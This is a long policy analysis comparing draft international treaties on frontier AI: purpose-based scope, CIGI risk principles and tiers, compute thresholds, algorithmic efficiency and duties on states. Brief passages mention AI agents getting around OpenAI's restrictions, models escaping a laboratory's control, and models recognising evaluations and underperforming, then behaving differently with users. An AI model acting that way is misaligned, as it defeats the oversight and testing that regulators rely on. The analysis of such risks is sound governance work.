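A scope clause based only on a compute limit can go out of date. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) allows states to regulate by other criteria, such as dangerous capabilities, but doesn't require them to.

The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem through its "general purpose criterion". Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* notes that chlorine is not on the convention's lists, yet the convention still forbids anyone to use it to harm people. A water company may own tonnes of chlorine, but an army that puts it in shells breaks the treaty. The criterion also covered the Novichok nerve agent that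 poisoned people in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, before states had added such agents to the lists. The lists mainly determine what parties must declare and open to inspection.

The criterion would work fairly well for deliberate misuse. Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* describes an experiment in which researchers changed the scoring of a drug-discovery model so that it favoured toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The model generated 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours. A ban by purpose would prohibit a weapons programme from doing this without restricting drug companies, and it would not have to list the 40,000 molecules.

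But a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Its developer may intend it for office work while one of its million users intends to make a weapon. The chemical rule on quantities helps inspectors judge intent, but a single copy of a model can serve either purpose. Perhaps the nearest equivalent would be to ask whether a model's capabilities and safeguards fit its stated use. A customer-service assistant, for example, does not need the ability to plan experiments on viruses. This test would exclude very little for a model that its developer sells as able to do almost anything.

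The criterion of peaceful intent doesn't work for loss of control, because a developer with entirely peaceful intentions can still lose control of an AI system. Scher and colleagues instead define superintelligence by its ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that ability, so they have the parties presume that any developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. This removes the need to prove intent, but the parties could also end up treating a university that trained an oversized translation model as a threat to humanity.

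International law can handle definitions based on effects. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) points out that the law of armed conflict already requires states to review new weapons whatever their physical form. But each state reviews its own weapons, so this is a weak precedent for collective decisions. CFG's policy brief *Double edged tech* finds no multilateral consensus on whether advanced AI is even a dual-use technology. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that AI is too diffuse to ban outright, unlike chemical agents, which states could clearly identify. This contrast is too sharp, since chlorine is both a common industrial chemical and a weapon. The essay also argues that bans usually collapse once a technology becomes central to military power, which is harder to rebut.

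The protocol should therefore define misuse by purpose and loss of control by a system's capabilities and safeguards. A compute threshold in an annex could then trigger declarations and checks, as the chemical lists do. If developers found a way to build a dangerous model below the threshold, the prohibition would still apply.

### What the CIGI principles would change

Suppose a company plans to train a model that could speed up drug development, and assessors think it might also help someone cause a pandemic. The parties could use the principles that Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest to argue about this case in several ways, some of which conflict.

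Under the principle of proportionality, restrictions must match the risk, defined as likelihood times severity. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths and a one-in-ten chance of 10,000 deaths both come to

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{9} = 10^{-1} \times 10^{4} = 1{,}000 \text{ expected deaths}.$$

The company's government could use this to resist any rule stricter than the ones for familiar industrial hazards with the same expected toll.

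The other parties could answer by citing the next principle, which requires restrictions to provide "reliable safety" from global catastrophe with an adequate margin of error. Under it, a risk of a billion deaths would justify stricter rules than a risk of 10,000, even if the expected number of deaths were the same. A margin of error also means restricting some harmless models. How much risk to tolerate should be set in the risk tiers, but the text should specify which principle prevails when principles conflict. For irreversible harm, the safety margin should prevail.

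The company could reply that its drugs would save millions of lives. According to CIGI's third principle, parties should accept global risks only where global benefits sufficiently justify them. New medicines might qualify if people everywhere could get them, whereas higher profits or a military advantage for one country would not. But if benefits can justify any risk, parties can also use them to justify giving up the safety margin. Parties could instead require every project to meet the safety standard before they consider its benefits.

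If the United States and China then approved the project by themselves, Brazil could object that the risk also falls on Brazilians. CIGI's principle that a legitimate and globally representative process should make all such decisions would support Brazil. The MIRI agreement would be hard to reconcile with that principle, since its executive council would initially consist of those two states. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said in November 2026 that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings". The ministry was responding to a group that excluded China, so its statement is weak evidence that China would share power in a group it helped to lead.

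Representation also conflicts with safety when time is short, because a representative body may need weeks to agree, while a training run can go wrong in hours. The principle would be more workable if it required representation only for decisions to accept a global risk and allowed a smaller body to order a temporary stop.

The last principle, consideration for future generations, is the vaguest, but it could change a decision. Germany's Constitutional Court relied partly on a constitutional duty to future generations in 2021, when it ordered lawmakers to set out emission cuts beyond 2030. In the drug case, the principle would give extra weight to extinction or any other permanent loss, because such a loss would affect everyone who might have lived later. This could conflict with the claims of patients who need the medicine now. The company could also argue that future people would benefit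 from its discoveries, and those people can't take part in the representative process to say whether they would prefer the discoveries or a lower risk of permanent loss.

### Precaution and the benefits it may block

Assessors will often disagree about the risk itself. Under the climate convention, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason for postponing measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This stops a government from using doubt as an excuse, but it doesn't specify how much to do. Cass-Beggs and colleagues go further and propose that regulators take a reasonable range of estimates and be guided by the most conservative ones.

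In the drug case, estimates of the chance of catastrophe might run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and regulators would use the highest, 1 in 100. If better tests narrowed the range to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000, their figure would fall twentyfold, so developers would have a reason to pay for better tests. But developers would also have a reason to pay for tests likely to produce low estimates, and a single alarmist estimate could block a useful model. The rule's effects would therefore depend heavily on who decides which estimates are reasonable.

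Founding Fuel's *Why AI needs a new safety architecture* makes the usual case for precaution, that regulators cannot learn from a disaster that leaves no second chance. Regulators made aviation safer by investigating crashes, but the world would not survive many AI disasters on this scale. The most official statement of the opposite view came from President Trump, who told leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the technology was "almost completely good" and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News.

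The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a more careful version of that objection, arguing that precaution can't guide anyone when there are risks on every side. Delaying useful AI is also a risk. Scher and colleagues accept that their halt would forgo beneficial capabilities, and people who die waiting for a drug will not get a second chance. But society as a whole can usually recover from a delay, and it could not recover from extinction. This justifies the strict rule for irreversible harm on a global scale, but not for every AI system that worries a regulator, and the text should state that limit.

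### Equal duties or differentiated ones

Under the climate convention, parties have "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should take the lead because they caused most past emissions and could best afford to cut them. The weakness was the fixed 1992 list of industrialised countries, which still left out China after it became the largest emitter around 2006.

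If an AI protocol copied that list, it would exempt one of the two main developers of frontier AI. It would be better to base each country's duties on how much frontier development and computing power it hosts, since this reflects both its contribution to the risk and its ability to act. States with many large data centres would have to license and inspect them and pay most of the common costs. A state with none would have few duties until someone built one there.

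The prohibitions should apply to all countries, because an uncontrolled system would be as dangerous in a poor country as in a rich one, and companies could move to wherever the rules were lighter. The later deadline that developing countries received for phasing out CFCs would therefore be a poor model for a ban on dangerous AI, though a similar delay might suit administrative duties, such as setting up a national regulator.

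The same prohibition can affect states unequally. If states froze AI development today, the leading countries would keep the best models and most of the chips, and the others would be promising never to catch up. States without nuclear weapons accepted a similar bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. Many of them think the nuclear powers have broken that promise. The compute-cap treaty repeats the promise almost word for word, as a duty to negotiate in good faith to end an AI arms race. Poorer states could more easily enforce a specific right to use safe AI systems, with money to pay for it, than a duty to negotiate.

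## Setting risk tiers and thresholds

A company can't tell from the protocol's objective and principles whether it needs a licence to train its next model. To settle this, Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose sorting AI systems into four risk tiers. The rules for each tier would be the same in every country.

### The four tiers

Systems that pose negligible risk to global public safety would face no common rules. Each government could regulate them or leave them alone, though harmonised liability laws might still apply. A translation app would presumably belong in this tier.

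Everyone involved in developing or using systems with manageable risk would need a licence. National regulators could issue the licences, but they would have to apply common standards, such as a safety evaluation by an outside body and enough cybersecurity to stop determined attackers from stealing the model's weights.

If the risk was higher but still tolerable, only an international joint laboratory could build and run the system. This would remove the competitive pressure that may lead companies and countries to cut corners on safety. If the risk was unacceptable, nobody, including the joint laboratory, could develop the system until better safety and control methods had lowered the risk.

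The tier names are confusing because a "tolerable" system is more dangerous than a "manageable" one. Safeguards also affect a system's tier. A model might drop from tolerable to manageable once its developer can protect it from theft, and it would move back up if someone published its weights.

The rules tighten most between the manageable and tolerable tiers. A company may sell a licensed system just below the line but may not build one just above it. Companies near the line would therefore have a strong reason to make their systems look safer than they are. Scholefield and colleagues avoid this step in their conditional treaty, which has no exemption for an international laboratory, but companies would then keep competing until someone ordered a pause.

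### Slow progress and fast progress

Cass-Beggs and colleagues test the tiers against two opposite futures. In one, AI advances more slowly than expected and researchers make breakthroughs in controlling it. Few systems, if any, could cause a global catastrophe, so national governments could handle most of them. States would still need common rules on a few matters, such as protecting the most powerful models from hackers and withholding the weights of models that could cause widespread harm. The joint laboratory would have little to do, and no system would be in the unacceptable tier.

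In the other future, AI advances quickly and nobody finds a reliable way to control it. Licensing would have to stop companies inside the system from making dangerous models and keep computing power away from anyone outside it. Many of the most advanced AI systems would move to the joint laboratory. Even the laboratory would not train the most powerful models it could, because they might escape its control.

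With tiers, the same text works whether AI advances slowly or quickly, so states wouldn't have to renegotiate it if a breakthrough suddenly sped up progress. But the joint laboratory would take years to build, so governments would have to pay for it before they knew whether they needed it. If progress stayed slow, it would look like a waste of money. Events in 2026 were closer to the fast scenario, since AI agents got around OpenAI's restrictions while the complexity of the tasks AI can handle kept doubling every few months. That is a reason to start on the laboratory early.

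### How much risk to accept

Cass-Beggs and colleagues distinguish the political question of how much risk people should accept from the technical question of how risky a particular system is. The parties have to answer both to draw the lines between tiers. Better evidence could settle the technical question, but governments could still disagree on the political one even if they agreed on the facts. One might accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster in return for a cure for cancer, and another might refuse. If governments asked scientists only whether a model was "safe", the scientists would have to choose an acceptable level of risk on everyone's behalf.

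Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that governments look at other dangerous industries when making the political choice. Nuclear regulators, for example, typically require a plant to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of severe core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts or breaks up.

Suppose a treaty set the same limit for the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe, and 20 systems ran for 30 years, each exactly at the limit. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

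$$1 - (1 - 10^{-4})^{20 \times 30} = 1 - 0.9999^{600} \approx 0.058,$$

or about 6 per cent, even though every developer had complied. With 200 systems it would be about 45 per cent. A limit per system therefore does not cap the total risk. To keep the total at 1 per cent with 20 systems, the parties would have to lower the limit to about 1 in 60,000 per year.

It would be better to set a limit on total risk for the whole world and divide it among states, although they would fight over the shares much as they have fought over emission cuts. Another reason for a joint laboratory is that a single system at the original limit would carry a total risk of only about 0.3 per cent over 30 years. The 20 systems might not be independent, because developers use similar methods. If they would all fail together or not at all, the total risk would also be about 0.3 per cent, but one mistake in the safety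 assessment could then apply to all 20.

The nuclear limit on core damage is too lenient for AI, because core damage is usually not a catastrophe. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the plant released little radiation. If each of the world's roughly 400 reactors were exactly at the limit, core damage would occur about once every 25 years. People might accept that rate for core damage, but not for global AI catastrophes.

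It would also be very hard to show that an AI system meets such a limit. Nuclear engineers know roughly how often pumps and valves fail, so they can estimate the chance that enough of them fail at once. Nobody has comparable data for AI. Showing from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe, equivalent to 20 systems running for 1,500 years each. Expert opinion can't yet provide this assurance either. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at 10 per cent or more. Cass-Beggs and colleagues themselves ask whether anyone can provide this kind of assurance for an unprecedented technology.

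Who bears the burden of proof may therefore matter more than the numerical limit. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". If developers had to prove their risk was below 1 in 10,000, probably none could do so for a frontier model, and the CIGI protocol would in practice come close to the MIRI agreement's halt. But if regulators had to prove the risk was above the limit, they would probably fail too, and companies could build almost anything. The protocol could put the burden on developers only above a certain level of capability or computation, which would require a trigger.

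### What should trigger a rule

| Trigger | Earliest use | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Outsiders can count it | Only loosely linked to danger, and goes out of date |
| Tested capability | Partway through training | Closer to the actual danger | Tests can miss abilities |
| Developer size | At any time | Spares small companies | A small developer can build or modify a dangerous model |
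| Expert judgement | At any time | Can cover cases nobody foresaw | Slow, and easy to dispute |

California's 2025 law covers developers who train models with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, but reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. A revenue threshold makes sense for duties that fall on a whole organisation, such as publishing a plan for managing risk. It would be a poor test for a prohibition, because a government laboratory has no revenue and a small company can retrain a large model that someone else has published.

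The EU's AI Act combines compute with expert judgement. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can contest the "systemic risk" label, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. An international panel could have the same powers, but its decisions would be harder to defend because the most important ones would concern American or Chinese companies and the panel would presumably include American and Chinese experts.

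Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training based on what the finished model can do. They propose limiting compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and a limit that applies only afterwards may come too late. A numerical limit also prevents some arguments over wording. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which was easier to apply than a ban on "large" tests would have been.

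### The figures in the drafts

| Draft or law | Training compute (FLOP) | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty | $10^{21}$ | Safety regulations, such as audits and risk assessments |
| Compute-cap treaty | $10^{24}$ | Ban on development and use |
| MIRI agreement | $10^{22}$ | Approval and monitoring by inspectors |
| MIRI agreement | $10^{23}$ | Ban on post-training runs |
| MIRI agreement | $10^{24}$ | Ban on any training run |
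| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties |
| Strategic Foresight Group | $10^{26}$ to $10^{27}$ | Closer scrutiny of models with exceptional capabilities |
| Conditional treaty | Left to AI safety institutes | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable |
| CIGI protocol | None | Depends on the assessed risk |

A company training a model with $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would use fifty times the compute that either ban allows. The EU's Act would allow the training with extra duties, and it would fall below the Strategic Foresight Group's band. Other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set thresholds across the same range. For example, Tolga Bilge's proposal would reserve training above $10^{23}$ FLOP for a joint laboratory and ban it completely above $2.5 \times 10^{25}$.

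Part of this gap comes from a disagreement about what the threshold is for. Scher and colleagues want a limit below the level at which they expect any model to be dangerous, with room for better training methods, so they deliberately chose one that some existing models exceed. One of these is V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. There is a precedent for setting a limit below existing levels in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The lower threshold in Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement, $10^{22}$ FLOP, is meant to spare hobbyists. Reaching it would take about a week with 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

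The Strategic Foresight Group's band mostly follows the figures that governments already use. According to GCSP, South Korea's AI law and a Chinese standards framework both use reference points near $10^{26}$ FLOP, and a draft bill in the US Congress proposes a similar one. This makes the band much easier to negotiate than a ban at $10^{24}$. But governments chose these figures to decide which developers to watch, so their agreement is not evidence that models below $10^{26}$ are safe.

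The group would pair the band with "demonstrated capabilities well beyond the prior state of the art". If a model had to meet both conditions, a developer could escape scrutiny by using slightly less computation. The capability condition is also a poor test of danger, because it would cover the first model that could help a novice make a pathogen but not later models with the same ability. The protocol should apply closer scrutiny if a model meets either condition, and it should define the capability condition by describing specific dangerous abilities.

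Two compute thresholds with the same number can set different limits if they count operations differently. The compute-cap treaty counts operations on 32-bit numbers. The MIRI agreement converts operations to a 16-bit standard or counts them as they are, whichever gives the higher total. Many chips perform 16-bit operations much faster than 32-bit ones, so if an agreement didn't specify the format, developers could choose whichever gave the lowest count.

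### How compute limits age

If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a limit set $M$ times below the dangerous level keeps its safety margin for

$$T = \frac{\ln M}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

With a tenfold margin and a threefold yearly fall, $T = \ln 10 / \ln 3 \approx 2.1$ years. With a sixfold yearly fall, $T$ is about 1.3 years.

Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, and Bengio and colleagues give a range of two- to sixfold. Both figures seem to come from the same 2024 study, so they are not independent evidence. Gundlach estimates only 1.6-fold in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, but holds the data and model size fixed, which leaves out some of the ways developers save computation.

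*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold, with a range of 1.5- to 7.5-fold. It gave the most weight to the efficiency of running models rather than training them, so the figure is only indirect evidence about a training limit.

Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models with later ones that matched them using less computation. The median fall was about tenfold a year, but individual cases ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds a median of 16-fold across capability levels and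 a weighted average of about 60-fold. It forecasts about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to 200-fold, which is almost too wide to plan with.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation | A tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 4.9 years |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Bengio and colleagues, upper end | 6-fold | 1.3 years |
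| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months |

The higher estimates measure "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that someone has already reached. This is the right quantity for a treaty because a regulator needs to know when a capability that now takes $10^{26}$ FLOP will take $10^{25}$. Catch-up may well be faster than progress at the frontier, since later developers can copy methods and train on the outputs of stronger models.

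Some evidence also suggests that a limit would become outdated more slowly once states enforced it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested training innovations at different scales. For very small models, together they cut the computation needed about eightfold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for language models over a decade. Most of the measured gain at 2023 scales came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the advantage of that switch grows with the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that past gains would have looked much smaller if computation had not been growing. A ban at $10^{24}$ FLOP would stop that growth, but a reporting threshold at $10^{26}$ would not. However, this evidence is about pre-training, and developers might find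 savings elsewhere.

Progress could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold, about two years of ordinary progress. One published paper could use up most of a tenfold margin. AI systems also now do some of the research that reduces the computation needed for training, which could speed up that reduction. Tadepalli simulated whether this feedback could sustain itself without more chips or researchers, and it did in 49 per cent of his runs. He warns that this figure is not a probability. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress.

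A drafter should therefore base the margin on how long a revision takes. If the parties review the limit once a year and need six months to apply a change, the margin has to last 18 months. A sixfold yearly fall would then require a margin of $6^{1.5} \approx 15$, and a tenfold fall about 32. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* provides for a review at least once a year, and cites Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who suggest one every couple of months. The limit could also fall automatically, for example by a factor of three each year, unless the body in charge decided otherwise, so that a deadlock would leave the rules stricter rather than weaker.

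But a falling limit covers more and more developers. Bengio and colleagues report that the computation behind the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a company whose largest run is a tenth of the limit would reach it in about 1.4 years, even if the limit stayed fixed. A limit that kept falling would eventually cover ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. A compute limit can therefore work only temporarily unless progress in algorithms slows down.

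### Post-training and inference

Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about which computation to count. Some would count only pre-training, while others would also count post-training and inference, the computation used to run a finished model.

If the limit left out post-training, a developer could stop pre-training just below it and do the rest of the training as post-training. The MIRI agreement mostly closes this loophole by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training and applying the separate, lower limit to work on existing models. But its definition of a training run does not add up successive runs, so a developer could perhaps train the same model a hundred times, using just under $10^{22}$ FLOP each time, and need no approval for any of the runs. A better rule would count all the computation that went into a model, including the training of any earlier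 model it was built from.

Inference is a harder problem. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have improved models' answers by letting the models work on a problem for longer before replying. The same trained model can therefore be more capable for a user with more chips, and a limit on training would not account for this. Scher and colleagues admit that a major innovation in how inference is used would threaten their agreement. They try to stop training before any model is dangerous to run, because controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

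Running a model also gets cheaper quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen about five- to tenfold a year. It attributes about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. At that overall rate, a dangerous task that costs $1 million in computation today would cost $1,000 in three to four years. A small criminal group might then be able to afford misuse that only a large company can afford now, so regulators should assess a model's tier before its release and reassess it while the model is in use.

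### What capability tests can miss

Developers and public institutes already test models for abilities such as planning cyberattacks, deceiving people and copying themselves to other computers. But Scholefield and colleagues describe this testing as an immature science. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can list every way AI might cause harm. Britain's AI safety institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe.

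Righetti doubts that a high score on a test for a dangerous ability proves a model dangerous, but thinks a model that fails the test is probably safe in that respect. If so, regulators could rely on tests more when placing a model in a low tier than in a high one. But this assumes that the model performs as well as it can in the test, which has become less certain as models have got better at recognising tests. A model that recognised a test might refuse to help with a virus or give poor answers, then behave differently with a user.

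Carmakers have exploited the same weakness. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Regulators could likewise test models in settings that closely resemble ordinary use, though a capable model may still notice the difference. They could also retrain a copy of the model on the dangerous task. If its score jumps after very little training, the model probably already had the ability. Retraining requires access to the weights, which companies guard closely and a government may treat as a security secret.

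GCSP sees growing agreement that developers should test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release, but testing only then is too late to prevent harm during training. The conditional treaty is better on this point because AI safety institutes would test models at intervals while they are being trained.

Each trigger misses something, so the protocol should use them in sequence. A company would declare any planned training run above a compute limit and treat the model as needing a licence from the start. Tests during training could move the model up a tier at once, but to move it down, the developer would have to provide evidence beyond test scores. An expert panel could also apply the protocol to a model below the limit, for instance if a small company had found a way to train it with much less compute.

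## Drafting the obligations on states

A compute limit or a failed test can show that a model is too dangerous to build, but someone needs the legal power to stop a company from building it. A treaty seldom creates that power directly, because its parties are states, not the companies that build frontier AI. If a company builds such a model, its government breaches the treaty only if the text obliges governments to control their companies.

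### How a treaty reaches a company

Normally each state promises to turn the treaty's rules into national law, which its regulators and courts then apply to companies. Scher and colleagues give two American precedents. Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American businesses, and it amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol.

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law implementing it until 18 months later. Until then, the government lacked the legislation it needed to make chemical companies declare their activities. An AI developer could replace its best model more than once in 18 months, so an AI protocol should require each state to have its implementing law in place on the day it ratifies.

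Someone has to enforce that law. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* recommends that states start by creating domestic authorities to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks.

A treaty can also leave companies out, as the Council of Europe's convention lets its parties do. The general rules of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, would not fill that gap. Under them, a state is responsible for its own officials and for people acting on its instructions or under its control, but not for a private company merely because it is based there.

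The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires the state to authorise and continually supervise them. An AI protocol could copy this rule, but governments accepted it when hardly any private companies operated in space. The United States and China would now have to accept it for some of their most valuable companies.

### The sphere of effective control

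Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest three obligations for states. A state must not allow anyone to develop or use a system that poses an unacceptable risk, unless the international community has authorised it. The state must enforce common standards, such as those on liability and the accreditation of outside evaluators. It must also cooperate fully when others check its compliance. All three obligations apply within the state's "sphere of effective control", a term the authors don't define.

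Courts have used "effective control" in at least two ways. The European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for human rights in northern Cyprus because Turkish forces controlled the territory. In 1986, the International Court of Justice used a much narrower test. It held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the Contra rebels it had armed in Nicaragua, because the United States had not controlled the specific operations. A government could cite the 1986 judgment to argue that it only regulates an AI company and does not effectively control it.

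Even the wider meaning leaves some cases unclear. Scher and colleagues consider a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each government could claim that one of the others had control. Their article on research therefore forbids each kind of help separately, including funding, hosting and supervising, so that every state involved has an activity to stop.

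The CIGI protocol could do the same by defining the sphere as a state's territory, the companies organised under its laws or run from its territory, and the chips those companies own or rent in any country. Some projects would then fall under two or three governments. If those governments gave conflicting orders, an order to stop should prevail.

### Effort or result

A duty of effort, which lawyers call due diligence, requires a state to take every measure a careful government would take. A state that has done so is not in breach if a company evades those measures. Under a duty of result, the state is in breach whenever the forbidden outcome occurs, however hard it tried to prevent it.

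Due diligence can be demanding. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described it as a duty to "do the utmost". The chamber added that the standard is stricter for riskier activities and can rise as knowledge improves. A government that relied on last year's tests of frontier AI might therefore fail to meet the standard.

If an AI protocol contained only a duty to prevent catastrophe, a careless government might stay in compliance until the catastrophe began. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, even though Serbia had not committed it. But the court also held that a state breaches this duty only if genocide takes place. The protocol therefore also needs duties to legislate, license and test, which a state can breach before anyone comes to harm.

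The drafts use different verbs to define what states must do. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* has each state "undertake to prohibit" dangerous systems, so a state could largely comply by passing a law and enforcing it reasonably well. The CIGI draft says no state shall "allow" them, which is ambiguous because a government can say it did not allow something it knew nothing about. The MIRI agreement requires each state to prohibit and prevent work on superintelligence, and "prevent" commits the state to a result. Scholefield and colleagues want states to "ensure" that a developer pauses, which is also closer to a duty of result.

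### A ladder of obligations

The lightest useful duty on states is to make frontier developers publish how they assess and limit severe risks. A state would need a disclosure law with penalties for false statements. Publication makes it harder for a company to neglect a danger unnoticed, but the company can still write a policy too vague to break, or rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient. An outside audit would help, because auditors can check whether staff follow the policy. Scholefield and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose visitors to nuclear sites read the procedures and interview employees about their attitudes to safety.

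A duty to test models before deployment should catch some dangerous abilities before the public can use them. The law has to specify who does the testing and how much access they get. Some researchers reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would have private auditors run routine tests by questioning the model as an ordinary user would, and have public bodies with security clearance test for the most critical risks. Those public bodies could examine the model's inner workings and retrain it. A state would meet this duty in name only if it let the company choose a friendly tester or attached no consequences to a bad result. If the law applied only to public release, a company could also use an untested model internally for months.

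Thieves who copy a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it anywhere. To reduce this risk, a state would have to set security standards for developers and data centres and send people to try to break in. The United States already inspects nuclear power plants for cybersecurity. This duty is probably the easiest for governments to accept, since it also protects their companies' secrets. But even a developer that passes every inspection could publish the weights itself, so the duty also needs a rule on which weights developers may publish.

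Under a licensing law, a regulator can refuse permission before a company starts work. The state must create the regulator, forbid unlicensed work above the threshold and require providers of computing power to turn away unlicensed customers. This reduces the risk from reckless developers and from ones the government doesn't know about. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that American providers collect information about each customer's business, staff and intended use, much as banks do. A customer could still divide a large training run among several providers, none of which would see anything unusual, so providers would have to report usage to one authority that could add it up. A regulator that approves every application provides little safety, so states should publish how many they refuse.

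Licensing does not help much if a model becomes dangerous halfway through training, so a regulator also needs the power to stop training after an adverse finding. The law should make the order take effect at once and leave any appeal until afterwards, because otherwise a company could appeal and finish training before the court decides. A government might still never use this power, or discover in an emergency that nobody knows whom to call. The compute-cap treaty offers a good remedy by requiring states to regularly test their emergency plans, including their ability to halt a training run or withdraw online access to a model.

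The heaviest duty is to ban a class of development altogether. It is the only one that doesn't depend on a regulator judging each dangerous project correctly. The state has to make the work illegal and set penalties large enough to deter it. If a company would gain $G$ from a banned project and has a probability $p$ of being caught, a fine $F$ deters it only if

$$pF > G.$$

If a company stood to gain $5 billion from breaking a ban and had a one-in-five chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $25 billion to deter it. Many companies could not pay that, so the law would probably have to threaten executives with prison as well. A state can also weaken a ban by accepting a company's claim that its general-purpose model is narrow, or by exempting its own laboratories.

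### The four drafts compared

| Draft | Main duty | Whom it binds | Trigger | What stays permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIGI protocol | Allow no unacceptable risk, and enforce common standards | States directly; developers, compute providers and users through licences | Assessed risk of a system | Low-risk systems freely, riskier ones under licence or in a joint laboratory |
| Conditional treaty | Audit developers, and pause work if the risk is unacceptable | States directly; civilian and military developers and cloud providers through national law | A compute threshold for audits, an adverse finding for a pause | Everything below the threshold, and models above it that satisfy the auditors |
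| Compute-cap treaty | Ban the largest models and all human-level AI | States directly; civilian and military developers and users through national law | Training computation, or human-level ability | Small models freely, medium-sized ones under regulation |
| MIRI agreement | Prevent superintelligence and work that materially advances towards it | States directly; developers, chip owners, chip makers and researchers through national law | Training computation, size of chip cluster, or type of research | Existing models, small training runs, approved medium-sized ones and most specialised AI |

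The compute-cap treaty is stricter than the MIRI agreement on existing models. It bans possessing and using models above its upper limit, as well as developing them. Dozens of existing models exceed that limit, so millions of people would have to stop using them, and anyone who had downloaded the weights of one would have to delete them. The MIRI agreement aims at a complete halt, but it would let people keep using these models.

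The conditional treaty would be easier to sign because it would change the least when it took effect. Companies could continue their work until they failed an audit. But the duty most likely to prevent a catastrophe would first apply when a government was under the greatest pressure to let its company continue.

### The MIRI agreement, article by article

Article I bans superintelligence, Article II defines the terms and sets the compute limits, and Article III creates an executive council and a technical body. Article IV contains the rules on training. Each state must forbid runs above the upper limit. Before a medium-sized run, it must give the technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors must then both approve the run in writing, whatever country the developer is based in. The developer could use only methods on an approved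 list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying behaviour. The body could also allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

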